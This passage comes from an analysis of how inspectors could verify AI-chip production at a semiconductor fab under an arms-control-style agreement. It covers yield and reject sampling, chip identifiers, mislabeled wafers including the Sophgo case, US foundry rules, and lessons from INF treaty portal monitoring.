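*ρ* measures how alike the dies on one wafer are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. Even when *ρ* is 0.05, testing all 63 dies on each wafer multiplies the required sample by 4.1, to about 15,400 dies on 244 wafers. Inspectors could avoid most of this increase by testing one die from each of 3,750 wafers, but they would have to handle many more wafers.

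The inspectors also have to agree with the operator on what counts as passing, because the same chips can give different yields under different test limits. In *Multiple Retest Systems for Screening High‑Quality Chips*, Yeh and Chen (2023) simulate a chip that must respond within 1,165 picoseconds, which 95 percent of the manufactured chips do. No tester measures perfectly, so the maker sets a stricter limit to keep slow chips from passing. With a limit of 1,082 picoseconds, 77.76 percent of the chips pass, and about 300 in every million that pass are bad. With a limit of 1,037 picoseconds, only 10 in a million are bad, but the share that pass falls to 63.42 percent.

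In their model, tightening the first limit by about 9 picoseconds, less than 1 percent, would lower the yield by 2.65 percentage points. An operator could therefore make the test slightly too strict, report the results truthfully and keep the dies that failed. It could justify the stricter limit by saying that its customers want reliable chips.

Inspectors could also wrongly suspect an honest operator of falsifying yield if their tester were more accurate than the operator's. At 300 bad chips per million, Yeh and Chen calculate a yield of 59.52 percent on a poor tester and 84.72 percent on one twice as accurate. The inspectors would have to measure the accuracy of both machines before treating a gap of a few percentage points as evidence of falsification.

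### Retesting the rejects

Inspectors can test far fewer dies if they sample only those the operator reported as failures. The example fab would report 1,512,000 failed AI dies a year, of which 100,000, or 6.6 percent, would work. By Baker's sampling formula, a random sample of 44 reported failures has a 95 percent chance of including at least one working die.

However, honest fabs also reject some working dies by accident. A dirty needle or a poor contact can make a good die fail, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology's Growing Role In Reducing False Defects* reports that these false failures look identical to real ones. It quotes Jack Lewis of Modus Test, a test-equipment company, who thinks the best anyone can expect from a retest is to recover about a quarter of a percent of rejects. At that rate, about one in ten samples of 44 rejects from an honest fab would include at least one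 working die. If 1 percent of honest rejects worked, more than a third of samples would.

A single working reject should therefore lead to more testing before anyone makes an accusation. With an honest rate of 1 percent, inspectors could test 100 rejects and raise the alarm if four or more worked. They would wrongly accuse an honest fab about 2 percent of the time and still catch the full diversion about 95 percent of the time. A smaller diversion is much harder to separate from ordinary testing errors. Every sample in this table gives about a 95 percent chance of detection:

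| Hidden chips a year | Dies to test for an independent yield estimate | Rejects to test if no honest reject works | Rejects to test if 1 percent of honest rejects work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,750 | 44 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 375,000 | about 450 | about 3,300 |

The sample of 375,000 is a tenth of the fab's yearly output of AI dies, so estimating yield is an impractical way to detect the smaller diversion. The sample of 3,300 rejects is manageable, but it is useful only if the inspectors know the rate to expect from an honest fab to within a fraction of a percentage point. They would have to learn that rate from fabs they had some other reason to trust.

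The rate also depends on when the inspectors step in. Fabs routinely retest rejects to recover good dies, and the patent *Systems and methods for reducing testing times on integrated circuit dies* gives a recovery rate of 25 percent or better as a typical reason to retest a particular type of failure. The operator should finish its own retests and declare the map final before the inspectors choose anything. The inspectors should also agree in advance how often they may repeat a test, because retesting until something passes could make any fab look guilty. A borderline part can pass on a second try by chance, and an engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *digging much deeper with unit retest* warns that repeated retesting in effect widens the limits.

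Dies that the fab rejected because nearby dies failed need a separate category. Most would pass a retest, so mixing them with ordinary failures would make the comparison useless. The verifier could ask for their positions on each map and the rule the software applied, then run that rule to check whether it rejects the same dies.

### Keeping the rejects

All of this assumes that the dies the inspectors test are the ones the operator reported. An operator left alone with a tested wafer can saw it up, keep the working dies reported as failures, and put dead dies in the reject tray in their place. To prevent this, the verifier has to lock the wafers away whole, with a final map, straight after the test and keep them there until inspectors have drawn their sample. The example fab would finish about 165 AI wafers a day, so a day's production would fit in seven carriers.

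Inspectors cannot rely on the operator's tester to recheck dies reported as failures, because a rigged tester could fail every die. They could mix in dies that the operator had reported as good and see whether those passed, but the tester's software might recognize a die from its identifier or its position on the wafer and return the result the operator had declared. Retesting at a laboratory outside the operator's control would be safer, though the laboratory would need the designer's test program and a probe card (the set of needles that contacts the die) made for that die design.

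After the freeze, the fab has to store the remaining rejects and count them. For any group of wafers, the numbers should add up:

*dies sawn = good dies shipped or in stock + rejects in the store + dies used in tests*

If the operator removed 100,000 dies from the rejects and replaced none, the store would be 6.6 percent short after a year. Storing the rejects would not be difficult. At full wafer thickness, an AI die weighs about 1.4 grams, so a year's declared rejects would weigh about 2.2 tonnes and have a volume of roughly a cubic meter. If a fab crushes its rejects on the day they are tested, it destroys the only evidence that could show it reported them correctly.

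An operator could try to make up the shortage with dead dies from a sister fab, or with chips that a packaging plant had ruined. Comparing the stored dies with the maps would make this harder. A die that failed because of a short circuit on one edge should still have that fault, and a substitute probably would not. The inspectors would need the detailed test results, since a map that marks a die only as "fail" would match any dead die.

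For chips awaiting destruction, Baker suggests having inspectors and cameras watch the chips being destroyed, or storing them until they are obsolete. For rejected dies, watching the destruction works only if inspectors have already tested a sample and counted the rest. Long storage gives inspectors more time to do this, but leaves the operator with a growing stock of dies that may be usable.

### Letting someone else decide which dies pass

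Chip designers that hire a fab already worry that it will report good dies as failures. Some researchers have proposed building a lock into each chip, so that it works only after the designer sends a key. *Hardware Metering* (Tehranipoor, 2018) points out that in several of these schemes, the designer unlocks the chips before knowing which ones work. A fab could therefore claim a low yield, ask for extra keys and sell the chips it had reported as failures.

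Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, propose that the designer, rather than the fab, decide which dies pass. Each die generates a secret random number, which it uses both to lock itself and to scramble its test responses. The die encrypts the number so that only the designer can read it. The fab runs the test but cannot tell correct responses from incorrect ones. It sends the designer the scrambled responses, the encrypted numbers and the dies' identifiers. The designer works out how a good die with each number would have responded and tells the fab which dies passed. After packaging, the dies are tested again with fresh scrambling, so that the packaging plant cannot replay the old responses. The designer sends keys only after this second test, and only for the chips that passed.

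Under this scheme, an operator gains nothing by spoiling a good die's test results, because the designer would mark the die as a failure and never send its key, so the chip would stay locked.

The scheme depends on a designer that wants to catch the fab. If the same state controls both, the verifier would have to hold the keys, and few governments would let a foreign inspectorate decide which of their country's chips may work. The fab also receives the complete design, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that an untrusted fab could tamper with it. An operator could try to make some wafers without the lock, but that would change the pattern on the silicon, and inspectors could look for the change.

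### Dies that partly work

A die marked as a failure on a wafer map may also still be usable. AI processors contain many copies of the same computing block, and makers can switch off a few faulty blocks and sell the rest of the die. If a hypothetical product has 100 blocks and at least 90 must work, a die with 80 working blocks is correctly rejected, but a state short of computing power could still use it. If 5 percent of the example fab's candidate dies were like that, it would have 189,000 of them a year, with as much computing power as about 150,000 complete dies. The operator could truthfully declare every one as a failure and still obtain more than the 100,000 chips' worth of computing power it wanted.

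Chipmakers also change the targets a die must meet to pass. SemiAnalysis describes rumors that Samsung lowered the planned graphics speed of a phone processor from 1.69 to 1.29 gigahertz because too few dies could reach the original target. One of its sources said that about 80 percent of dies met the relaxed targets for speed and power. A yield figure therefore means little unless the operator also declares the targets used to calculate it, and a verifier would want to know about every change to them.

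The agreement could avoid the argument by extending the rule for engineering wafers to single dies. Any die with the AI pattern would then count as an AI chip, whatever its test result, until inspectors had seen it destroyed, so the operator would have no reason to lie about yield. Inspectors would still need to check that the dies going into the furnace were the ones on the list, but they could do that by counting and identifying them, without judging their quality. Operators would probably object to guarding more than a million nearly worthless dies a year.

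### The Samsung allegations of 2022

Samsung, TSMC's main competitor in making advanced chips for other companies, reportedly investigated in 2022 whether current and former executives had fabricated yield figures for its 5- and 4-nanometer processes. Wccftech's *Samsung Investigating Fraudulent 4nm Advanced Chip Technology Yields* attributes this to a February report by the Korean outlet Infostock Daily. TechPowerUp's *Samsung Employees Being Investigated for "Fabricating" Yields* (2022) extends the allegation to the 3-nanometer process and gives the alleged motive as getting the processes approved for commercial production. The investigation reportedly included an audit of the money Samsung had set aside for improving yields.

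Samsung replied that it carried out such reviews regularly and could give no further details, according to *Fraud at Samsung's chip division under investigation after huge order loss* (Farooqui, 2022). In March, the head of its chip division told shareholders that the company was working on yields for its most advanced chips and that improvements would take time, according to Android Police. *Samsung defies market worries over its chip business* (Jang, 2022) reports that by late April, Samsung called the market's concerns overblown. It said that the 5-nanometer yield was mature and that the 4-nanometer process was improving as expected after some delay. In June, Samsung replaced ten senior executives in the chip division. KED Global, citing people familiar with the matter, linked the reshuffle to the disappointing yield of a phone processor.

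Samsung's statements show that it had trouble with yields, but not that anyone falsified the yield figures. None of these reports cites a document or court finding that shows falsification either. Wccftech noted at the time that no other publication had corroborated the fraud claim. SemiAnalysis found the reports credible because so many Korean outlets and experts repeated them, but this is weak evidence because the outlets may share a source.

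The alleged lie was also the opposite of one that would hide chips, because the executives supposedly claimed that more dies worked than really did. A fab that exaggerates its yield soon has too few chips to deliver, and the official quoted by Infostock Daily said that doubts arose because the company was struggling to deliver enough chips to fill its orders. If the allegation was true, Samsung's own management, which could demand any test record, became suspicious only when deliveries fell behind. An outside inspectorate looking for understated yield would get no such warning, because the fab would have more chips than it admitted to and no customer would go short.

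A customer that pays for whole wafers loses a chip with every false failure, so it has good reason to question the wafer map and might notice that the yield is understated. But Qualcomm and Nvidia had negotiated to pay Samsung for each good die, according to SemiAnalysis's sources. A customer with that kind of contract pays nothing for failed dies, so it has much less reason to care whether the failures are real.

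### Chip identifiers and a record that nobody can quietly change

An inspector may later be able to detect a hidden die through its electronic chip ID (ECID). The fab normally writes the ECID during wafer test by blowing tiny fuses in the die, as Cankaya explains, so the identifier and the pass-or-fail result date from the same stage. The inspector can read the ECID through a few test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. Nobody can restore a blown fuse electrically. A cheat could garble the identifier by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would mean exposing the silicon and rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam, which is hard to imagine anyone doing to 100,000 chips.

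Cankaya wants TSMC to protect its archive of these identifiers with a cryptographic commitment. The company would compute a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each chip's record, then keep combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remained. Each time it added a batch of records, it would publish only the root. The root reveals nothing about the chips, but changing any record would change it. If the example fab did the same for a year's 3.78 million AI dies, the operator could later prove what it had recorded about one die by revealing that record and 22 hashes, one for each round of pairing, while keeping the rest of its yield data secret.

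The proposal responds to smuggling and the risk from insiders. Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025 over the alleged theft of TSMC's process secrets. Cankaya reasons that employees who can photograph confidential screens might also be able to erase chips from a database. With a published root, TSMC or an inspector could detect any such edit.

A commitment would also help at the reject store. If the operator had to publish the root of each day's wafer maps before inspectors chose their sample, it could not change a "fail" to a "pass" after learning which dies they wanted to see.

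But a hash can show only that a record hasn't changed since the root was published. If the operator had already listed a working die as a failure, the hash would not reveal it. Cankaya concedes in a footnote that the original record could be fraudulent, but considers the threat somewhat contrived, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments wanted them and press TSMC to cooperate without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. That argument is reasonable for chips TSMC has already made, but much less reassuring when applied to a state that has signed a limit on AI chips and directs its own fab, which has a reason to falsify the record from the start.

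The commitment does give the verifier a fixed record to compare with any chips found later. Suppose that inspectors find a working AI chip in an undeclared data center and use its ECID to identify the wafer and position it came from. If the committed record lists that die as a failure, the operator cannot change the entry. The operator might claim that one chip failed because of an honest testing error and was then stolen from the reject store, but this explanation would be much less plausible for a whole rack of chips.

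A careful operator would try to prevent this by leaving the identifier blank or by giving the hidden die the ECID of a declared one. A blank identifier would be a violation if the agreement required every AI chip to have one. A copy is harder to catch. Tehranipoor notes that a fab can put the same tag on several chips, and that the chance of coming across two matching tags among millions is small. Detection is more likely if the agreement also records where each declared chip is. Inspectors who found a copied ECID in a hidden data center could then check the declared chip's registered location for a chip with the same ECID.

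Tehranipoor also describes identifiers that a fab cannot copy, because they come from random variations in the silicon. These would prevent two chips from sharing an identifier, but someone has to measure each die's identifier and enter it in the database. If the operator does that at wafer test, it can leave out the dies it means to keep. A chip missing from the database would still expose the operator, but only once an inspector found it.

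## Mislabeled products: AI chips declared as something else

The scrap store, the reject tests and the wafer balance for AI products depend on knowing which wafers carry AI dies. An operator can report its starts, scrap and yield truthfully and still hide chips by declaring AI wafers as wafers of phone, networking or cryptocurrency-mining chips. In the example fab, where half the output is not AI dies, the operator would need to mislabel 2,650 wafers a year, or 106 of the 2,400 lots it declares as other products.

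Most checks on wafers and machines would then find nothing wrong. Deliveries of blank wafers would match wafer starts, every carrier on the floor would have an entry in the MES, and the machines would have logged the expected hours. Electricity and chemical use would look normal, because AI wafers and phone wafers made on the same process need much the same work. Even a separate count of exposures for each mask would agree with the declaration if the operator had registered a set of AI masks under the false name.

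The label can mislead a verifier in three ways:

| Form | What is false | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False product name | The fab's own label for the wafer | A look at the wafer, which does not match the declared product |
| False customer or specification | What the order states about the buyer or the chip's performance | An expert reading of the design, or the discovery of the chip in use |
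| Design just below the threshold | Nothing | Only a better definition of an AI chip |

A false product name is more convincing if the named product's die is about as big as the AI die. A wafer holds about 600 phone processors of 1 square centimeter, but only 63 of the AI dies. An operator that recorded 2,650 AI wafers as phone processors with a 94 percent yield would have to account for about 1.5 million phone processors that do not exist. A phone company outside the state's control would not confirm receiving them. Mining chips have the same problem because they are usually small too. The largest networking chips are better cover because they are nearly as big as AI dies, so the die counts would roughly match.

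How much a false customer name matters depends on the agreement. Under export controls, the same chip can be legal for one buyer and illegal for another, so a false name can make an illegal sale look legal. If an agreement counted every AI chip regardless of who ordered it, a false name would only obscure where the chips went, but a false specification would still keep them out of the count.

### The Sophgo order

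In the best-known case of mislabeling, a customer is suspected of deceiving a fab. The Chinese technology company Huawei has been under strict US export controls since 2020, and TSMC may not make chips for it without a US license. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made an advanced chip for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. In October 2024, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made.

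TSMC stopped shipping to the suspected intermediaries and began an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The US Department of Commerce also investigated. Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that Sophgo's chip matched one in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Neither Sophgo nor TSMC has published the order, so the public doesn't know what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's purpose and performance.

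Estimates of the quantity differ by about a million dies, ten times what the example fab's operator wants to hide in a year. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, wrote that government officials had told it there were more than 2 million dies and that Huawei now had them all. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Neither figure comes from a published production record.

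The size of the possible fine provides a rough check. Reuters' sources expected a penalty of $1 billion or more, and the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, which implies orders worth at least $500 million. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, that would be 50,000 wafers. A total of 2 to 3 million good dies would then mean 40 to 60 per wafer, which is plausible for a large die. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), written within days of the discovery, put the amount at thousands of wafers, which now looks too low.

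The case seems unresolved. Cao (2025) noted in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear in April 2025 how or when it would end. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable for nearly three million chips but did not mention a settlement. No settlement or fine appears to have become public since.

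Accounts also differ on which Huawei design TSMC made. CSIS and Reuters' sources say it was the 910B. Tom's Hardware argues that Huawei had redesigned the 910B for a Chinese fab, and that the dies TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 were for the original Ascend 910. TSMC had made that chip openly for Huawei from 2019 until September 2020. Tom's Hardware also says that TSMC had no part in the later 910C, but the House committee's letter cites a TechInsights finding that TSMC made critical parts of it. Tom's Hardware's account of the versions may therefore not be reliable.

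If Tom's Hardware is right about the original 910, however, TSMC already had the design in its archive when the Sophgo order arrived. Software that compared new layouts with old ones would probably have found the match before TSMC started the first wafer. Even a redesigned version might have shared large blocks with the old one. Instead, the dies were discovered in a chip already in use, after TSMC had shipped most or all of them.

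### When the fab is the one lying

TSMC's production records in the Sophgo case were presumably accurate. The MES would have shown the right number of wafers, made from the masks the customer had ordered and shipped to the address on the order. Once TechInsights identified the die, TSMC could look up who had bought it. TSMC also had reason to help because it faced a large fine and depends on American technology.

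All of these advantages disappear when the operator lies about its own products. The operator knows what the design is, because it has made the masks, tested the dies and tuned the process to improve their yield. It can invent the customer or use a state-owned company that will confirm any order. Questions about a customer's owners and address are central to export enforcement, but they are useless if the verifier has to ask the cheater. A chip found in use may be traced to a record that lists it as a networking chip, or to no record at all.

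However, an operator that mislabels AI chips still has their pattern on its wafers. Export officials usually cannot inspect each wafer a foreign fab makes, so they rely on paperwork about customers. Inspectors with access to the fab floor could compare the wafers with the paperwork.

### American rules for fabs

US regulators first tried to make fabs more suspicious of their customers. Under rules issued in October 2023, fabs were supposed to treat an order as a warning sign if the product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, explained why this had not been enough.

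Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into a product that exceeded the limit. Contracts could forbid a fab from analyzing the customer's design file, and even with the file, it can be hard to work out how fast the chip will be. BIS therefore wanted measures that were easier to verify. A fab knows which manufacturing process it used, and together the fab and the packaging company can establish the number of transistors.

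The January 2025 foundry due diligence rule reversed the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip. A fab can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, or meets certain conditions on location and reporting. Otherwise, an approved packaging company, or the fab itself if it does the packaging, can attest that the finished product is under the transistor limit, which is about 30 to 40 billion depending on the memory and the year, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. If a designer qualifies only by meeting the conditions, the fab must send BIS quarterly reports of product names and quantities.

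Doubts about this rule lasted for much of 2026. In June, two senators urged BIS to stop fabs from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). The week before, experts including Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, had said that front companies for Chinese firms might still be able to order custom chips. In August, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to make clear that the rule remained in effect, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026). BIS had also extended the deadline for designers to join the approved list from April to December 31, 2026, according to its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026).

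A stricter rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It gives fabs and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and the limits depend on where the designer or its parent company is based (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), fabs can no longer infer a chip's performance from the specifications the customer provides.

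TSMC could previously check the computing power of certain Chinese designs itself and clear those below the limit. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC can no longer do this for the customers affected. Two people familiar with the matter said TSMC has told staff to halt those customers' orders at 16 nanometers and below unless they get a US license. The customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometer chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers could use TSMC's 7-nanometer process until the rule took effect.

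An agreement could borrow this presumption and count every wafer made on an advanced process as an AI wafer until inspectors had cleared its design. The operator would then gain nothing by calling an AI wafer a phone wafer unless it could also get the false design cleared. An inspector could confirm which process was used by measuring the spacing of the transistors. But the presumption would also cover many harmless chips. Morales says the 16- and 14-nanometer processes are a decade old and that the new controls threaten phone, television and car chips.

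The attestations would be less useful in an agreement. BIS's first list of 24 approved packaging companies includes TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which all run fabs. Approving them is reasonable if the regulator trusts them and is worried about their customers, but under an agreement a fab operator would be vouching for its own declaration.

### Designs just below the line

An operator that stays under a threshold doesn't have to lie. Patel and colleagues describe a case involving CXMT, a Chinese maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. US controls introduced in 2022 covered advanced memory processes according to their half-pitch, half the distance between neighboring lines in the memory's repeating pattern. CXMT's process had a half-pitch of 18 nanometers, so the controls applied to it.

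The 2023 rules introduced a new formula for half-pitch, which put CXMT's process just outside the controls. CXMT kept the same process but changed its name from 17 or 18.5 nanometers to 19. Patel and colleagues call the new formula very fortunate for CXMT and point to lobbying by Applied Materials, an equipment maker that had earned more than $3 billion from CXMT. They do not show that the lobbying caused the change in formula.

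Inspecting CXMT's fab after the rules changed would not have revealed a violation, because there was none. The parties to an agreement could catch such a problem earlier by applying any proposed definition to every registered design and process before it takes effect, and listing those that would no longer be counted. If an unchanged product appeared on that list, the parties would at least have a reason to debate the definition.

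AI dies could escape in a similar way. Suppose an agreement counted only dies larger than 400 square millimeters. The operator of the example fab could split its 800-square-millimeter die into two dies of just under 400 square millimeters each and have a packaging plant join them. This would probably improve the yield, since a defect would spoil half as much silicon. At the defect density used earlier, the Poisson model gives a yield of 60.7 percent for the large die and 77.9 percent for each half. Evading the size limit would therefore benefit the operator, apart from the cost of the new design and of joining the halves.

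BIS deals with this by counting the transistors in the whole package. A verifier at the fab sees only separate dies, so it would need the packaging plant's records to apply the same rule. It could instead count each die in proportion to its computing power, so that half an AI die counted as half an AI chip. This method would still need a lower limit to exclude phone processors, but if the limit were very low, building a powerful system from dies below it would be harder than joining two halves.

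### Comparing masks with registered designs

To detect a false product name, the verifier first needs a true description of each product. The agreement could require the operator to register the layout of every design, including designs for products other than AI chips, before starting the first wafer. The layout is a set of computer files that describe the pattern of each layer.

Inspectors could then take a mask from a lithography machine, scan it and compare its pattern with the registered file. Mask makers already find defects using machines that compare masks with design files. Checking one or two of the roughly 70 masks should be enough, because two unrelated products differ throughout almost every layer.

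Inspectors should pick masks from machines that are processing declared non-AI lots, because the operator could otherwise show them a genuine set of networking masks and keep the AI set in another cabinet. If the operator had used its declared AI masks for the mislabeled lots, the machines would have logged about 4.4 percent more exposures on those masks than the declared AI lots required. To avoid this discrepancy, the operator would need a second set of AI masks registered under another name. An independent mask maker would have a record of that order, but a fab with its own mask shop could make the set itself.

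If the operator registered the AI design as a networking chip from the start, the mask, the wafer and the file would all match. Someone would then have to study the layout and judge what the chip can do. BIS's warning about design files applies here, but inspectors often have an easier task than measuring exact performance. A typical AI die has many copies of the same computing block and wide connections for high-bandwidth memory along its edges. A specialist should be able to distinguish it from a phone processor. A networking processor that also does some AI arithmetic would be much harder to classify.

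Inspectors could also ask for a finished chip and measure its speed. The design can run at least that fast, but it might be able to run faster, because the operator could have switched off some of the blocks for the test. To check for this, inspectors would have to compare the number of blocks in the layout with the number that were running.

The Sophgo case suggests another use for the registered files. Software could compare each new design with a library of known AI designs and flag any that shared large blocks with them. This check would not require anyone to judge a chip's performance, and it would work whether the customer or the fab was lying. But it would miss an entirely new design, and the operator could rearrange an old one enough to defeat a simple comparison.

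Chip designers will object to all of this because a layout contains their most valuable secrets. The comparison could run on a sealed computer that reported only whether two patterns matched. Both sides would have to trust that computer, and an expert judging an unfamiliar design would still need to see much of it.

### What a microscope can show

Inspectors can also check the wafer itself, so they don't have to trust that they were shown the right mask. Narrow lanes where the saw will cut separate the dies, so inspectors could measure die size with a ruler. If a wafer is declared as phone processors of 1 square centimeter but has dies of 8 square centimeters, the declaration is false.

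To tell an AI chip from a networking chip of similar size, inspectors would need to see the layout. On a finished wafer, the upper layers of wiring may hide the blocks underneath from an ordinary microscope. Infrared light passes through silicon, so an infrared camera behind the wafer can often show how the large blocks are arranged, although not individual transistors. Inspectors could also choose an unfinished wafer, before the fab has covered the lower layers.

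Recognizing a mislabeled wafer is much easier than proving that a chip contains nothing beyond its registered design, because the operator has to disguise the whole pattern rather than a small addition. The check can also use a wafer image too coarse to reveal how the circuits work, so designers might object to it less than to a full scan of the mask.

The inspectors should photograph the whole wafer, because an operator could hide a few AI dies among phone processors. Fabs sometimes print several designs on one wafer, especially for prototypes. If the example fab spread its hidden output over all 60,000 declared non-AI wafers, each would carry about three AI dies, and an inspector who looked at one spot would probably miss them. However, the fab would have to change masks for every layer on every wafer, which would slow its lithography machines considerably.

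### How many lots to examine

Inspectors do not have to photograph every wafer. Let *N* be the number of lots declared as non-AI products in a year, and *M* the number that really carry AI dies. If inspectors choose one lot at random, the chance that it is honest is

*1 − M/N*

If they choose *n* lots independently, the chance that all of them are honest is

*(1 − M/N)ⁿ*

The inspectors fail only if this happens. For a probability *p* of catching at least one mislabeled lot, they set the chance of failure equal to 1 − *p* and solve for *n*:

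*n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)*

This is Baker's sampling formula applied to lots. In the example fab, *M* is 106 and *N* is 2,400, so 4.4 percent of the lots are mislabeled. A 95 percent chance of detection requires *n* = log(0.05) ÷ log(0.9558) = 66.3, which rounds up to 67 lots a year, or fewer than six a month.

The answer changes a lot with the size of the fab and of the diversion:

| Case | Mislabeled lots | Declared non-AI lots in the group sampled | Lots to examine for a 95 percent chance |
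|---|---|---|---|
| Example fab, 100,000 hidden chips | 106 | 2,400 | 67 |
| Same, but all booked as networking chips that make up a tenth of non-AI lots | 106 | 240 | 6 |
| Fab ten times as large, 100,000 hidden chips | 106 | 24,000 | about 680 |
| Example fab, 10,000 hidden chips | 11 | 2,400 | about 650 |

The formula allows inspectors to pick the same lot twice. If they never do, they need fewer lots, 66 instead of 67 in the first case and about 570 instead of 650 in the last, which is still only eleven a week. The networking case shows why inspectors should take extra samples from products with large dies, where an operator would most want to hide AI wafers. They should still take some from every product, or the operator would choose one they ignored.

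The calculation assumes that the list of lots is complete, so it does not apply to ghost lots, which are not on the list. It also assumes that the operator cannot predict the inspectors' choice or swap the wafers afterward. Inspectors should therefore choose a lot and go straight to its carrier.

Another assumption is that inspectors recognize every AI wafer they image. If they recognized only 80 percent, they would have to examine 84 lots instead of 67. If the operator had registered the AI design under a false description and the inspectors had accepted it, they would recognize none, however many lots they examined.

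The formula treats each lot as either entirely correctly labeled or entirely mislabeled. An operator might instead put five AI wafers in each of 530 lots of networking chips. Mixing wafers this way would not help the operator if inspectors picked one wafer at random from each lot they chose, because 4.4 percent of the wafers would still be mislabeled. If inspectors photographed every wafer in each chosen lot, mixing would make detection much more likely.

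The 95 percent chance of detection also applies to a full year of inspections. If the 67 lots are spread evenly over the year, inspectors have only a little over a 50 percent chance of catching the operator in the first three months. To have a 95 percent chance every quarter, they would need to inspect 67 lots a quarter, or about five a week. A single wafer that did not match its label would be strong evidence, since no processing error turns a networking chip into an AI chip. The most likely innocent explanation is that someone put a wafer in the wrong carrier. Inspectors could test that by examining the rest of the lot and checking whether a declared AI lot was one wafer short.

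## Getting hidden wafers and dies out of the factory

The operator can't use hidden wafers or dies until they leave the fab. Ghost wafers, falsely scrapped wafers and wafers from dropped child lots all have to leave without a shipping record. If the fab cuts its own wafers, working dies reported as failures also have to leave this way. Mislabeled wafers leave in declared boxes, with paperwork that lists the wrong product.

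If the fab ships whole wafers to a packaging plant, working dies can also leave on a declared wafer whose map falsely lists them as failed. Someone at the packaging plant then removes them. Inspectors at the fab's exits would see a correct shipment, so they would have to watch the packaging plant's exits as well.

### A van a year or a cupful a day

The example fab's hidden output takes up very little space:

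| What leaves | Volume | Weight of silicon |
|---|---|---|
| 2,650 whole wafers in 106 carriers | About 7 cubic meters, one large van | 340 kilograms |
| 100,000 cut dies, packed solid | 62 liters, a large suitcase | 145 kilograms |
| One day's share of the dies, about 274 | 0.17 liters, a small cup | 0.4 kilograms |

Packing that keeps the dies from scratching one another might multiply their volume by ten, but a year's worth would still fit in a few boxes.

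Whole wafers are easier to catch than loose dies. They won't fit in a pocket, and searches of vehicles and large bags should find most of them. The operator would have to get about two boxes of undeclared wafers through the gate each week, along with about 92 declared boxes. Loose dies could leave in a lunchbox, a drum of waste or a crate of machine parts going out for repair. A die is nearly all silicon with a few microns of metal on top, so a metal detector would probably miss it.

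An agreement could therefore ban wafer saws at the fab and allow cutting only at declared packaging plants. Hidden wafers would then have to leave the fab whole, unless the operator had a secret saw. The store for rejected dies would also have to move to the packaging plants.

### How inspectors watched missile factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the main precedent for watching a factory's exits. American inspectors lived beside a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official American history, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant around the clock. They could patrol the fence but could not enter the plant. The monitoring ended on May 31, 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction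 Agency.

The treaty gave each site one main gate for large cargo and allowed at most two other exits, which the inspectors monitored with sensors. Before a shipment large and heavy enough to be a banned missile reached the gate, the host had to declare it. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light to carry such a missile. If a vehicle was big enough but the host said it held something else, the host had to prove that.

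A banned missile could also have been passed off as a permitted one at Votkinsk. The plant still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and its first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The two missiles traveled in similar canisters and railcars, but inspectors could tell them apart by the second stage, which was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25. The treaty let inspectors X-ray the railcars and, eight times a year, choose a canister and look inside.

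The X-ray machine was not in use until about twenty months after the monitoring began. On March 1, 1990, Soviet officials refused to let the Americans scan a railcar carrying a missile, and the railcar sat in a building at the gate for more than a week. On March 9 the Soviets moved it out unscanned, and two more missile railcars left the same day. Inspectors had measured all three by hand and looked into one canister, and the two governments settled the dispute by the end of the month. A chip agreement would need working scanners from the first day and a rule that a disputed box stays in a jointly locked storeroom until the two sides agree.

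### What a gate at a fab could catch

The INF procedures used a size limit. The later START treaty kept this approach, and the US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* required the host to give 30 minutes' notice before any covered object large enough to be a monitored item reached the gate. A size limit could work for whole wafers, because inspectors could ignore anything too small to hold a 30-centimeter disc. It would help little with loose dies, because almost everything that leaves a fab, including people, is big enough to conceal one.

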